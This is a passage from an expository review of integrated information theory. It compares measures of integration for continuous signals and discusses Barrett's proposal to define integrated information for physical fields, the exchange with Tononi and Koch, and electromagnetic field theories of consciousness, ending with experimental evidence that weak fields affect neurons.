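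Both papers change what is subtracted from the whole, whereas *integrated information decomposition* explains where the negative values come from. It sorts information into pieces that are redundant (available from either part), unique to one part, or synergistic (available only from both together). According to *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), whole minus sum contains all the synergy and all the transfer between the parts, minus the information that both parts hold redundantly in the past and in the present. The whole contains this redundant piece once, but the formula subtracts it twice, once for each part. Adding it back gives a revised measure, Φ_R. An earlier version, *Beyond integrated information* (2019), found that the corrected value tends to zero as the noise correlation becomes high.

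No definition of redundancy is generally accepted, and the value of Φ_R depends on which one is used. One common definition is the smallest amount of information that any one past variable carries about any one present variable. In the example, this is 0.212 nats with independent noise and 0.479 nats with correlated noise, so Φ_R is 0.298 and 0.032 nats, respectively.

### How the measures compare in simulation

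Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested six measures on simulated networks with Gaussian noise. These were the four measures that predate the decomposition, integrated synergy (the information in the whole minus the most that the parts can provide without being combined), and causal density (the average flow of information from one variable to another). They also corrected the published Gaussian formula for Φ*. To compare the definitions alone, they divided the networks only into equal halves and left out the normalisation.

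They began with the same two variables as above. The formulas give these values in nats:

| Measure | Independent noise | Noise correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the whole | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Whole minus sum | 0.086 | −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.211 | 0.861 |
| Decoding (Φ*) | 0.147 | 0.001 |
| Geometric (Φ_G) | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Integrated synergy | 0.193 | 0.016 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.015 |

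Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should approach zero as the noises become identical, because the whole is then just a set of copies. Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density all approach zero. Φ_G stays at 0.206 however close the correlation comes to 1, and drops to zero only when x and y are the same variable. One could defend this behaviour because the physical connections have not weakened, but the disagreement is then about what integration means, which simulations cannot settle.

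The measures differed less in how they ranked the eight-variable networks than in the values they gave them. Mediano and colleagues scaled six networks to the same overall coupling strength. A one-way ring scored highest on four of the six measures, and a fully connected network scored lowest on most. Barrett and Seth's earlier test gave every connection the same strength and put the rings in the opposite order, with 0.128 nats for a two-way ring and 0.065 for a one-way ring. The ranking therefore depends on what is held constant. Networks with a more complex layout did not score higher. For several measures, the correlation with a standard index of "small-world" structure was around −0.4, although six networks are too few to support a firm conclusion from that.

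In random networks, all the measures except Φ_G were highest at an intermediate density of connections. Whole minus sum behaved erratically throughout, and stochastic interaction mostly followed the noise. Mediano and colleagues recommend further work on Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density as measures of complexity, but warn against treating any of the six as a generalisation of phi.

*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem in a chain of randomly moving particles joined by springs, a model that can be solved analytically. Neither whole minus sum nor Φ_R reliably increases with spring stiffness. For two particles, each with a weak pull of 0.1 towards its resting place, whole minus sum is zero without a spring, −0.089 nats with a spring constant of 0.1, −0.128 with 0.3, and −0.018 with 0.45.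 The spring makes the particles move together, which adds redundancy faster than it adds what the measure counts as integration.

Liardi and colleagues also found that information measures matched the mechanics better for individual particles than for coarse-grained quantities. The centre of mass moves like a single free particle with or without springs, because the internal forces cancel. A description at that level therefore does not reflect the coupling.

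Two other recent comparisons use discrete systems, as any comparison with phi itself must. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, proposes four synergy-based measures that respect both limits even for a single state, and compares them with IIT's own practice in simple deterministic networks. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, calculate Φ from IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0, φ_s and an older type of measure for simulated agents learning to steer around a track. Higher integrated information was associated with better prediction by the agent's internal model, weakly in some cases and more strongly in larger models.

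*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies measures by how they divide the system, which distributions they compare and how they quantify the difference. This gives 5 × 12 × 7 = 420 combinations, of which only a handful meet a short list of reasonable requirements. All of the measures depend on a choice of variables, and a different choice for the same signals can change the result.

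### Signals without noise

Every measure in the table depends on noise. If the past predicts a continuous signal perfectly, the unexplained variance is zero and the mutual information is infinite. Suppose a signal has a variance of 1. If the past leaves 0.01 of that unexplained, the information is ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats, and if it leaves 0.0001, the information is 4.6 nats. There is no upper limit. Once the whole and its parts are all infinite, subtracting one from the other has no meaning, and Barrett and Seth accordingly say that their measure is undefined for deterministic systems. (The two-variable example escapes because noise is all that keeps it moving. With weaker noise the signals shrink in proportion, and the whole still carries 0.511 nats.)

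Real recordings always contain some noise, but part of it comes from the amplifier, and a brain's measured integration should not increase just because the amplifier is better. A field that obeys Maxwell's equations exactly has no noise to use.

*Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics* (Tajima and Kanai, 2017) avoids the infinity by counting dimensions instead of nats. It considers two variables that follow smooth deterministic rules and influence each other. Knowing the present values of both variables normally narrows their past values to a few points, which have dimension 0. Knowing only one variable's present value leaves its own past value uncertain along a line, so inferring each variable's past separately leaves a two-dimensional region. The measure is the difference between these dimensions, 2 − 0 = 2. It is 0 for disconnected variables and 1 when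 only one variable drives the other.

Stretching or smoothly bending a variable's scale does not change these measures, so they do not depend on the choice of units. A researcher may not need to record both variables, because under fairly general conditions the history of one signal is enough to reconstruct, in distorted form, everything that drives it.

The measure's scale is very coarse. Mutual influence scores 2 whether it is strong or barely detectable. One-way influence scores 1, where the cuts in IIT 3.0 and 4.0 give zero, so the measure does not reproduce the theory's treatment of feed-forward systems. The history of the driven variable alone scores 2, more than the pair. Tajima and Kanai regard this as an analogue of IIT's exclusion of other systems, but it would seem to favour muscles over the brain that controls them. They expect noise between the brain and muscles to prevent this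 in real bodies, but their exact results hold only for deterministic systems, and estimating dimensions from noisy data is difficult.

### What observed statistics leave out

Tononi's group rejects observed frequencies as a prior, and the two approaches can give very different results for an inactive circuit. If none of the circuit's signals vary, they contain no information about their past, so every measure in the table gives zero. IIT considers what the circuit *would* do in each of its possible states, so a grid of inactive logic gates can have a very high Φ. Barrett and Seth accept this difference, describing the older measure as concerning a system's capacity and theirs as concerning a process, which they relate to William James's view of consciousness as a process.

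Observed statistics also cannot establish what causes what. Suppose a hidden source drives x now and y one step later. The past of x will help predict y, although x has no effect on y. Oizumi and colleagues call the interactions in their geometric measure "causal" but explain that they mean statistically inferred causality, which need not be physical causality.

The choice of prior matters more in some systems than in others. Barrett and Seth built a version of the older measure for continuous signals whose prior is the most uncertain, or maximum-entropy, distribution compatible with the variance of each variable. In eight of their nine networks, this prior and the observed distribution gave nearly the same result. In the ninth, the observed distribution gave 0.250 nats and the maximum-entropy prior gave 0.125, because the two led to different cuts. Fixing the variances makes a maximum-entropy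 prior possible, but those variances also come from observation.

In *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, Kearney (2026) derives the prior from a broader principle, maximum caliber. This means choosing, among all probability distributions over a system's possible *histories*, the most uncertain one that satisfies given constraints. Information is then the deviation of the actual dynamics from that baseline. Kearney uses this method to recover the cause and effect repertoires of IIT 3.0 and presents it as a way to handle new kinds of dynamics. The thesis sets out the version of IIT for finite, deterministic systems in discrete time, and its announced applications are to Markov chains and Ising models, which are networks of two-state units.

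Extending this to continuous dynamics would require specifying which constraints to impose. Fixing the mean and variance of an unbounded variable gives a Gaussian baseline, and other constraints give different baselines. Oizumi and colleagues noted that no principle in IIT 2.0 selects the constraints.

Even laboratory studies often convert continuous signals to discrete ones. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) applies Φ_R to electrical recordings from living neurons, after reducing the activity at each electrode to two states. The result depends on the width of the time window, so the paper computes Φ_R at seven widths from 1 to 64 milliseconds and takes the largest value.

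### Proxies and the perturbational complexity index

Researchers sometimes describe these measures as estimates of phi, as in the title of *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*. Barrett and colleagues object that one quantity approximates another only if both are well-defined and the difference between them has a known limit. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, and physicists can calculate the largest possible error. Gross domestic product is a proxy for a country's standard of living, because the two are related but no formula limits the difference. The measures for continuous signals are also proxies, because phi has no value for a brain against which to measure their error. Barrett and colleagues add that these measures reflect at most two of the six axioms, information and integration.

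They consider the *perturbational complexity index* the most successful proxy. Unlike the measures above, it requires researchers to intervene by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse through the skull. They record the response by EEG and calculate how diverse it is. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response stays near the stimulated spot and looks much the same at every electrode. When people are awake, it spreads further and varies more, so the index is higher. Doctors also use the index to assess brain-injured patients who may be conscious but cannot show it.

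The index is good evidence that consciousness in humans accompanies widespread and varied brain activity, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed it without IIT. It is much weaker evidence for Φ, because a pulse to one region is a single kind of intervention, while calculating Φ requires the response to every possible state. Studies have related the index to an earlier version of Φ in small systems of logic gates, but nobody can do the same for a realistic model of a whole brain, because memory in such a model leaves Φ undefined.

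Barrett and colleagues therefore separate weak IIT from strong IIT. Weak IIT is the search for measurable features of brain activity that help explain differences between conscious states, using whichever measure works in a given experiment. Under strong IIT, an experience *is* the structure that the theory's formulas describe, in any physical system. The results of the pulse experiments fit weak IIT as well as they fit strong IIT, and arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the broadcasting of information across the brain. Only strong IIT includes a claim about electromagnetic fields or quantum states as such, and a useful proxy is not enough to support that claim.

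## Barrett's proposal to define integrated information for fields

Strong IIT is a claim about all matter, and fundamental physics describes matter as fields. Barrett (2014), in *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, concluded that the theory needs new mathematics that applies directly to a field rather than to a network of units. Barrett's field integrated information hypothesis keeps the idea that consciousness is integrated information, but locates that information in the configuration of a fundamental field. Under this hypothesis, the amount of consciousness in a patch of field is the amount of its intrinsic integrated information, and the geometry of the informational structure determines what the experience is like. In a human brain, the relevant field is the electromagnetic field.

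### From a basic property to the electromagnetic field

Barrett begins with IIT's claim that consciousness is as basic a property of matter as mass or charge, and reasons that a basic property must belong to something basic. In current physics, the basic things are fields. Each kind of particle, such as the electron or the photon, has its own field, and the particles are small ripples in it. Neurons signal electrically, and their signals mostly behave classically, without noticeable quantum effects. So if consciousness is a basic property, human consciousness must come from the brain's electromagnetic field.

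Barrett's argument also depends on the premise that only fundamental entities can carry intrinsic information. Barrett's reason is that anyone who describes a system at a higher level has chosen that level, so the information partly reflects the choice. This reason does not justify so strong a premise, because some higher-level properties are the same whoever describes them. For example, a closed loop of rope is either knotted or not, even though no fundamental particle is knotted. The argument only requires that something in the physics, rather than an analyst, fixes the level of description.

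Proponents of IIT claim that it meets that weaker condition by choosing the grain with the highest φ_s. If such a maximum always existed, neurons could carry intrinsic information even though they are made of smaller things. The case for fields therefore depends heavily on the maximum being undefined, which Barrett and Mediano did not argue in detail until five years later. They also call it debatable whether a system's consciousness should depend on the scale that gives the highest phi at a given moment.

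The premise also creates a problem for the electromagnetic field. Barrett counts a field as fundamental if it is not a combination of simpler fields. In the standard model, the electromagnetic field is a mixture of two fields that also make up the field of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force. This is not decisive, because those two fields can equally be written as mixtures of the electromagnetic and Z fields. A more serious difficulty is that the smooth field of Maxwell's equations is a large-scale approximation to a quantum field. Barrett treats both levels as equally fundamental because they describe the same field. But then the classical level has to be chosen as the one that matters for consciousness, and Barrett wanted to avoid such choices.

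Barrett supposes that all fields have the potential for consciousness, because physics treats them as symmetrical at the origin of the universe, but that only the electromagnetic field can realise much of it. Electromagnetism both attracts and repels, acts over long distances and makes chemistry possible. The strong and weak forces barely reach beyond an atomic nucleus, gravity only attracts, the Higgs field is almost uniform, and the fields of matter particles generally vary only at the quantum scale.

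This is convincing for anything the size of a brain, but as a general claim it relies on an informal sense of "complex". Gravity has drawn the matter of the universe into an enormous web of filaments and clusters, and without a formula nobody can say how complex that web is compared with a nervous system.

*Sensing Qualia* raises a different doubt, that the brain's fields may be by-products of neural activity that do not drive further thought and action. This would matter a great deal in IIT, where something that only receives influence from a system is not part of it. The objection applies to the weaker field that spreads through the surrounding tissue, but not to the field across a neuron's membrane, which opens and closes the channels that produce the neuron's signals. Barrett sees neurons as the scaffolding that sustains a complex field, and holds that neither can exist without the other.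 Barrett therefore rejects the suggestion, from some earlier electromagnetic theories of consciousness, that a conscious slab of cortex would still have a reportable experience if its outgoing connections were cut, because cutting them would change the field.

### One photodiode, two amounts of information

A photodiode conducts a current when light falls on it. In Tononi's earlier work it has 1 bit of intrinsic information, because it has two states, on and off. Barrett considers it as a piece of matter. The electrons in its wire fluctuate individually among many states. The field produced by the diode and its circuit has two stable configurations, but each excludes countless other configurations that an electromagnetic field could have, as well as the other stable one. The amount of information should therefore be something other than 1 bit.

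The diode example shows that the two-state description leaves something out, but not how much. Barrett gives no alternative figure, and simple counting does not supply one, because the result depends on how finely we divide the space. Suppose we divide the space around the diode into 1,000 cells and call the field in each cell either weak or strong. If "on" picks out exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, it specifies 1,000 bits. If we halve the width of the cells, there are 8,000 of them, and the same state specifies 8,000 bits. Maxwell's equations also rule out many of the combinations, because the field at one place constrains the field next to it.

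Tononi's group could reply that the example concerns an old version of the theory. In IIT 4.0, a diode that only passes a signal along has a φ_s of zero. Even with feedback, the two-state description would count only if its φ_s were higher than that of every finer description. This reply works for the photodiode if φ_s has a value for those finer descriptions.

The philosopher John Searle had already objected to the theory's use of information. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books* (Koch, Tononi and Searle 2013), he argued that information in a nonconscious system exists only because a conscious agent attributes it to that system, as people do with computers. Koch and Tononi replied that this had always been their starting point. Barrett's example supports Searle about the labels "on" and "off", but Searle could say the same about a field, whose values are also just physical magnitudes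 until someone treats them as information. A field formula would have to measure a structure that exists whether or not anyone reads it.

### Requirements for a field formula

Barrett holds that a true measure of intrinsic integrated information must have the same value for every observer. It must not depend on:

- the units of distance and time;
- the position of the origin of the coordinates, or the direction that counts as up;
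- the scale for charge or field strength;
- a model that someone has made of the system beforehand.

The formula should also be continuous in space and time and apply to any patch of spacetime. Finer measurements of the field would then give better approximations to its true integrated information. A discrete formula could always miss structure at a finer scale.

A fundamental quantity should also be the same for observers who move relative to one another. A charge at rest has only an electric field, but someone moving past it will measure a magnetic field as well. All observers measure the same value for some combinations of the two, such as E² − c²B² (where E is the electric field, B the magnetic field and c the speed of light), so a formula could use those. However, Barrett and Mediano point out that any formula for consciousness must also determine where one system ends and another begins,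 and that comparing a system with its parts requires a measure of distance between configurations that does not depend on an observer's choice. A continuous field has no separate connections to replace with noise, and Barrett does not define a cut through it.

A successful formula would remove the need to search through different ways of dividing a system into components and states, but it might not settle the question of scale. Barrett writes that a tree has no complex electromagnetic field and so would have only very minimal experience. That may be right at the scale of centimetres, but at the scale of atoms the field inside wood is extremely intricate and very strong. At the typical distance of the electron in a hydrogen atom, the nucleus produces a field of about 5 × 10¹¹ volts per metre, compared with roughly 10⁷ across a neuron's membrane. A formula that uses field values at the finest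 detail will include this atomic structure in both wood and brains. It would have to rank the brain far higher without an added rule to ignore the atoms.

### No formula so far

Barrett gives no formula and says nobody yet knows how to calculate intrinsic information for a photodiode or anything else. Later work has not supplied a formula. In 2019 Barrett and Mediano still discuss what would follow if someone obtained one, and in 2026 Barrett and colleagues still call the reformulation a suggestion. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (2023) extends the formalism to entanglement, but only for finite-dimensional systems such as quantum logic gates. It does not cover continuous fields, which have infinitely many independent values. Sanfey (2023), in *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, however, credits Tononi's group with having adapted the formalism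 to fundamental physical fields, including quantum entanglement.

Even with a formula, a direct test would be difficult, because no instrument can record the brain's three-dimensional field in full detail. Barrett defends the project by comparing it to string theory, which physicists pursue for its logic and elegance without immediate experimental tests. String theory, however, already has equations to study. Barrett also argues that a theory of this kind might have practical use in predicting which arrangements of neurons can generate consciousness.

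Barrett speculates that a formula might succeed if it used thermodynamic entropy in place of Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a system's state. Thermodynamic entropy also depends on how someone describes the system, even though it seems to belong to the system itself. It depends on how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a macroscopic description, and someone has to choose which variables that description includes. For example, removing a barrier between equal amounts of two gases raises the entropy if we count them as different substances, but not if we count them as the same. Entropy also doesn't measure integration, since even a warm, featureless gas has high entropy.

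The other suggestion is to use only the geometry and topology of the field at a single instant, which would remove the need for a prior and for transition probabilities. Barrett and Mediano acknowledge that this would change the foundations of IIT. The theory would map a physical structure onto the structure of an experience and have less to do with the mechanisms that move a system from one state to the next. They think mechanisms would still matter, because only a complex set of mechanisms can produce a system with many complex configurations.

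That reply does not show that producing a configuration is enough to be conscious. Suppose an array of transmitters, none of which affects the others, reproduced the field of a waking brain for one instant. Under an instantaneous formula, the array would have that brain's experience for that instant, whereas under IIT in its present form it would have none, because its parts form no causal whole. The proposal would therefore give up the principle IIT uses to distinguish networks with feedback from networks without it.

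An instantaneous formula also conflicts with the requirement that all observers agree, because in relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. If two events on opposite sides of a brain 15 centimetres wide are simultaneous for the brain's owner, they happen about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds apart for someone driving past at 30 metres per second. This difference is negligible in neuroscience, but a fundamental quantity needs an exact definition. The formula would have to use a region of spacetime, or there would have to be a physical reason to prefer one definition of "now".

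### The 2016 exchange with Tononi and Koch

Tononi and Koch's *Consciousness* (2015), published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, presented IIT as a theory of what experience is and which physical systems can have it. The following year, the journal published Barrett's response, *A comment on Tononi & Koch (2015)*, and Tononi and Koch's *A reply to Barrett (2016)*. According to Sanfey's summary, Barrett objected that phi tends to infinity on a continuous field if nothing specifies the grain, and that phi can never be exactly zero because real physical interactions always run in both directions.

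The earlier examples of ever finer levels illustrate the objection about infinity, and a field makes it worse because one can also divide space into ever more units. But whether phi becomes infinite depends on the version of the theory. Mayner and colleagues now require a system to have intrinsic differentiation, which they liken to an intrinsic "indeterminism". A field that follows Maxwell's equations exactly has none at its finest grain, so its phi there would be zero rather than infinite. Any positive value would have to come from a coarser grain, where the missing detail makes the next state uncertain.

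The objection about two-way interactions concerns IIT's claim that feed-forward networks have zero integrated information. Electric charges push on each other, including inside a computer chip, so the value is exactly zero only for the circuit diagram, not for the physical chip. Tononi's group could still predict that a feed-forward computer has almost no consciousness, but would have to show that the returning influences are too weak or too local to unite the computer into a single system.

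Sanfey reports that Tononi and Koch conceded these points but maintained that spacetime may not be continuous at the fundamental level. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (Sanfey, 2024) later says that they accepted the critique but not the electromagnetic hypothesis, and that they noted that whether spacetime is discrete at the Planck scale (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) remains an open question. The concession matters more than the defence because it means that two of the theory's leading proponents agreed that its mathematics did not yet work for a continuous field.

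One possible defence is that spacetime is discrete at the Planck scale, which would make the number of states finite. The maximum over grains could then exist, and it might still lie at the level of neurons. Barrett had already considered the Planck scale in 2014 and objected that no complex structures exist there. Sanfey also finds it hard to see what physics at that scale has to do with experience. Neither objection is quite fair to this defence, which needs the Planck scale only to limit the number of states.

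But for this defence to work, each of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁰¹ cubes one Planck length wide in a brain would need a finite number of states, time would have to advance in steps, and the next state would have to depend only on the present one. No established theory of physics implies that all of this is true. If IIT relies on discrete spacetime, its central quantity will be well-defined only if future physics turns out to have this form.

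### Deriving the physical from cause–effect power

Tononi's group has a deeper reply that does not depend on the Planck scale. IIT defines physical existence as cause–effect power, so one cannot first use physics to establish what is fundamental and then look for consciousness there. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) apply this view to the choice of discrete units in their *Reply to Rourk*, which responds to a suggestion that the brain may combine quantum and classical mechanisms. They write that discrete units are a simplification but also reflect a commitment to "operational physicalism" and "operational reductionism", which together imply that cause–effect power should account for everything that anyone can manipulate and observe. To apply IIT to a scientific model that uses continuous time, one has to divide the time into steps.

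On this view, the electromagnetic field is a compact description of how moving one charge affects another elsewhere. The equations use continuous quantities, but interventions have limited precision, so a large enough finite table of interventions and their results might include every detectable effect. The subtitle of Tononi and Boly's (2025) account of the theory, *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, describes the reverse of Barrett's procedure. *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* illustrates how different the resulting picture is. By mass and energy, the universe is full of huge bright objects and a person is a speck, but by integrated information it is mostly empty. A light bulb exists extrinsically, as a form in space and time, whereas an experience exists intrinsically.

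The reply blocks Barrett's inference from what physics treats as fundamental to what must be conscious, but it defends finite tables less well. Over a range of 100 millivolts, a voltmeter accurate to 1 millivolt distinguishes about 100 levels, and one accurate to 1 microvolt distinguishes about 100,000. The limited precision belongs to the voltmeter, and an intrinsic quantity cannot depend on the choice of instrument. The theory still needs an observer-independent reason why the series of finer tables ends or why one of them gives the highest value.

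IIT's definition of existence is also open to dispute. Sanfey notes that Plato took causal power as proof of existence, while IIT also requires the converse, that whatever exists has causal power. Anyone who thinks that charge has a nature beyond what it does will reject the converse and the claim that a table of interventions completely describes a field.

A further objection is that this account fits badly with realism, the view that the world exists independently of anyone's experience. IIT accepts realism as the best explanation of what we experience. Cea and colleagues (2023) raise the objection in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*. Only conscious wholes exist for themselves, yet an investigator has to start the calculation from units such as neurons, which are not separately conscious while they belong to a larger complex. If those neurons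 exist only in the investigator's experience, the table describes the investigator's mind rather than someone else's brain. If they exist independently, it makes sense to ask what they are like physically, including whether they are continuous, before asking what is conscious.

Barrett and colleagues read IIT as implying that substrates of consciousness fill space and time without gaps, so that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one. In this picture, most substrates have almost no content, and their boundaries shift as matter moves. This might ease the tension, because no matter would exist wholly outside consciousness. But drawing the boundaries requires comparing φ_s across patches of real space, and the theory cannot yet define those values. IIT 4.0's rule for ties might also leave gaps wherever matter is perfectly uniform.

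In the same paper, Barrett and colleagues restate the case for fields more cautiously than Barrett had in 2014. They write that the present formalism "seems incompatible" with IIT's aim of describing the fundamental substrate, and that one can posit a role for the electromagnetic field. They add the practical argument that a theory of fields might lead to better proxy measures, since continuous variables usually suit brain recordings better than discrete ones. They are agnostic about whether anyone can make the algorithm both well-defined and compatible with current physics.

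## Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness and their claim of physical integration

Barrett's field hypothesis still lacks a formula for integration. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020), the biologist Johnjoe McFadden argues in effect that a field needs no formula, because it already combines information at every point in space. His conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory, first outlined in 2000, identifies consciousness with complex information that is in the brain's electromagnetic field and can influence neurons. If the theory is right, networks of logic gates lack the integration that consciousness requires, however high their phi.

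### Integration in time and integration in space

McFadden starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that information is physical. He infers that integrated information must exist in something physically integrated and must be able to change something physical as a unit. An AND gate, which switches on only if both its inputs are on, does not meet this condition, because its single output bit cannot contain both inputs, and the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. Similarly, when a computer recognises Jennifer Aniston in a photograph, no physical state at any moment contains all the information that went into the answer, and the computer may already be processing the next photograph when it outputs her name.

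McFadden argues that computers integrate information in time, by combining it over a series of steps, and that neurons do the same, because each one passes on only its firing rate. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden (2023) extends the argument to IIT, arguing that the last gate in a computer that forecasts rain integrates all the weather data in IIT's causal sense but physically receives only a few bits.

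Fields, by contrast, integrate in space. Gravity at a point on the Earth's surface combines the pulls of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. Likewise, the electromagnetic field at a point combines the contributions of the charges around it. A thousand phones in different places can also pick up the same broadcast. McFadden counts only this integration in space as physical integration.

The theory predicts that consciousness should accompany synchronous firing, because the fields of neurons that fire out of step tend to cancel. McFadden cites an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. In two early visual areas, slow changes in the local field potential (the voltage between cells) followed what the monkeys perceived, but the firing of neurons did not. Synchrony can also matter to neurons that communicate only through synapses, although McFadden sees no obvious reason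 why it should. A neuron adds up inputs over a few milliseconds, so inputs that arrive together are more likely to make it fire. The experiment therefore fits both field theories and synaptic theories.

### Three related theories

The neuroscientist Susan Pockett holds that conscious perceptions are "identical with certain spatiotemporal electromagnetic patterns" in waking mammalian brains. As Barrett describes the theory, these patterns are radial with a neutral region in the middle, and appear when activity circulates within the cortex. McFadden notes that Pockett's field, unlike the cemi field, has no effect on neurons. Her theory therefore conflicts with IIT, which holds that only what makes a difference exists.

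*Fields or firings?* (Hunt and Jones, 2023) suggests that the brain's local and global electromagnetic fields may be the primary seat of consciousness, working together with synaptic firing. Hunt's general resonance theory adds that shared rhythms unite these fields. *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* (Strupp, 2024) describes fast local oscillations as nested within slower ones that extend further, with the slowest shared rhythm integrating the whole. The theory also attributes rudimentary consciousness to matter at every level.

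Strupp's own variant identifies consciousness with the changing pattern of electric and magnetic forces among the ions of the cerebral cortex. A salt solution has many ions but no overall pattern, and a pair of charged metal plates has only a single contrast between positive and negative. Strupp places consciousness between these two extremes and compares a generalised epileptic seizure to the plates charging and discharging.

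### Adding fields at a point

Maxwell's equations in empty space are linear. If two field patterns each obey the equations, so does their sum,

E = E₁ + E₂,

and each pattern develops exactly as it would without the other. Two torch beams that cross come out unchanged. (Quantum theory predicts a slight scattering of light by light, but it is far too weak to matter in a brain.) The fields of two neurons can therefore overlap everywhere without either having any effect on the other.

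The summed field also contains less information than the comparison with a broadcast suggests. At one point and one instant, it consists of six numbers, three electric and three magnetic, however many neurons contributed. If one of those numbers is 5, the contributions could have been 2 and 3, or 1 and 4. A phone can recover a film from the field only because its receiver selects one range of frequencies and collects the signal over many minutes, which is integration in time by McFadden's own definition.

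Strupp makes a similar objection to the cemi theory. Once waves combine, nobody can identify the originals without already knowing something about them, so the combined wave may contain less information than the originals. Strupp therefore attributes integration to the forces between charges instead. But those forces add in the same way, and a charge responds only to their total, so the objection applies to Strupp's variant too.

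McFadden's design for an AND gate made from fields has two transmitters and a receiver, which can be anywhere within range. Suppose each transmitter contributes a field of strength 1 at the receiver:

| Transmitter A | Transmitter B | Field at receiver | Output if threshold is 1.5 | Output if threshold is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | off | off |
| off | on | 1 | off | on |
| on | off | 1 | off | on |
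| on | on | 2 | on | on |

With the higher threshold the device is an AND gate, and with the lower one it is an OR gate (on if at least one input is on). The field is the same in both cases, so the rule cannot be in the field. McFadden says that the receiver applies the rule, but the receiver is charged matter whose output comes after its inputs, as in an ordinary gate.

If IIT's cut separates two field patterns in empty space, the loss is zero, because the next state of each depends only on its own present state. The way the patterns add at a point is therefore not the irreducible causal influence that counts as integration in IIT.

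The result can be different when neurons are present. The field from neuron A may open channels in the membrane of neuron B, and B's field may do the same to A. Cutting this influence would then change what each neuron does next. The influence runs through the charged matter of both cells, and in IIT's table of transition probabilities it would look the same as a pair of synapses. It could raise the φ_s of the two neurons, but under IIT this would not be a reason to identify the conscious system with the field instead of the neurons.

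The field's integration depends on how we divide it. The value is zero when the parts are whole field patterns. If the parts are small cells of space instead, the field in each cell affects the neighbouring cells a moment later, which is how light travels, so a cut between cells could cause a loss. This does not help the cemi theory much, because the same is true of light crossing an empty room.

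McFadden does not have to accept IIT's test, but his cemi theory also requires integrated information to change something physical. In the brain, the electromagnetic field does this only by acting on charges.

Hunt (2026), in *The goo that binds us*, relies on addition even more directly, arguing that overlapping fields bind the colour, shape and motion of an object into one percept. At the frequencies of brain activity, Hunt describes the field in tissue by the equation

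∇²E ≈ μσ ∂E/∂t,

which relates the field's variation in space to its rate of change, using the tissue's magnetic permeability μ and conductivity σ. This equation is linear too, since doubling E doubles both sides. Hunt says that nonlinear effects arise at the membranes of neurons, which is reasonable, but elsewhere suggests that field patterns interact nonlinearly with one another, which the equation rules out.

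Hunt also emphasises speed. At about 50 kilometres per second, a field disturbance crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 3 microseconds (Hunt sometimes gives milliseconds), much faster than any nerve signal. That speed would let the field transmit signals very quickly, but would not make separate signals combine.

The contrast between fields and matter is open to question. Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, point out that nuclei and electrons occupy less than one part in 15,000 of an atom's space, and that electromagnetic fields permeate the rest. In this sense, neurons and logic gates are both electromagnetic objects. This supports the view that consciousness in the brain has an electromagnetic basis, but it undermines McFadden's claim that the brain's field integrates information in a way its matter cannot.

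### Evidence that weak fields affect neurons

Unlike Pockett's theory, the cemi theory requires the brain's own field to influence neurons. There is good evidence that fields of about the same strength can do this.

In *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) applied electric fields to slices of ferret cortex, which produce a slow rhythm of active and silent periods in a dish. According to the review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, constant fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up the rhythm by shortening its silent periods, and alternating fields synchronized the rhythm with the field. Fröhlich and McCormick found that the weakest effective fields were within the range that occurs in living brains.

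Fröhlich and McCormick also applied fields with waveforms previously recorded in live animals, which strengthened the rhythm. In another test, described in *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation*, electronics used the slice's own activity to modify its field in real time, and this too affected the rhythm. The field has only a tiny effect on any one cell, but in their model it changes the membrane voltage of many connected neurons at once, and the synapses between them amplify the effect.

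Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, measured the effect in individual cells. ("Ephaptic" describes influence through electric fields rather than synapses.) They placed up to 12 electrodes in and around pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in slices of rat brain. The fields changed the voltage across the cell membrane by less than 0.5 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a change of roughly 15 millivolts to fire, so such fields cannot make it fire by themselves, but they can shift when an already active neuron fires. In these experiments, firing locked strongly to the field, especially when the field fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

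Later experiments extended these results to other preparations:

- In three live ferrets, *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* found that fields below 0.5 volts per metre could influence the timing of neurons.
- Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, report that Lee and colleagues (2024) found such timing effects in both rodent and human neurons. Excitatory cells followed slow and fast fields, while inhibitory cells mainly followed fast ones.
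- *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves* applied alternating fields of 0.3 to 8 volts per metre to cortical slices, and found that periodic stimulation can also break up a synchronous rhythm.

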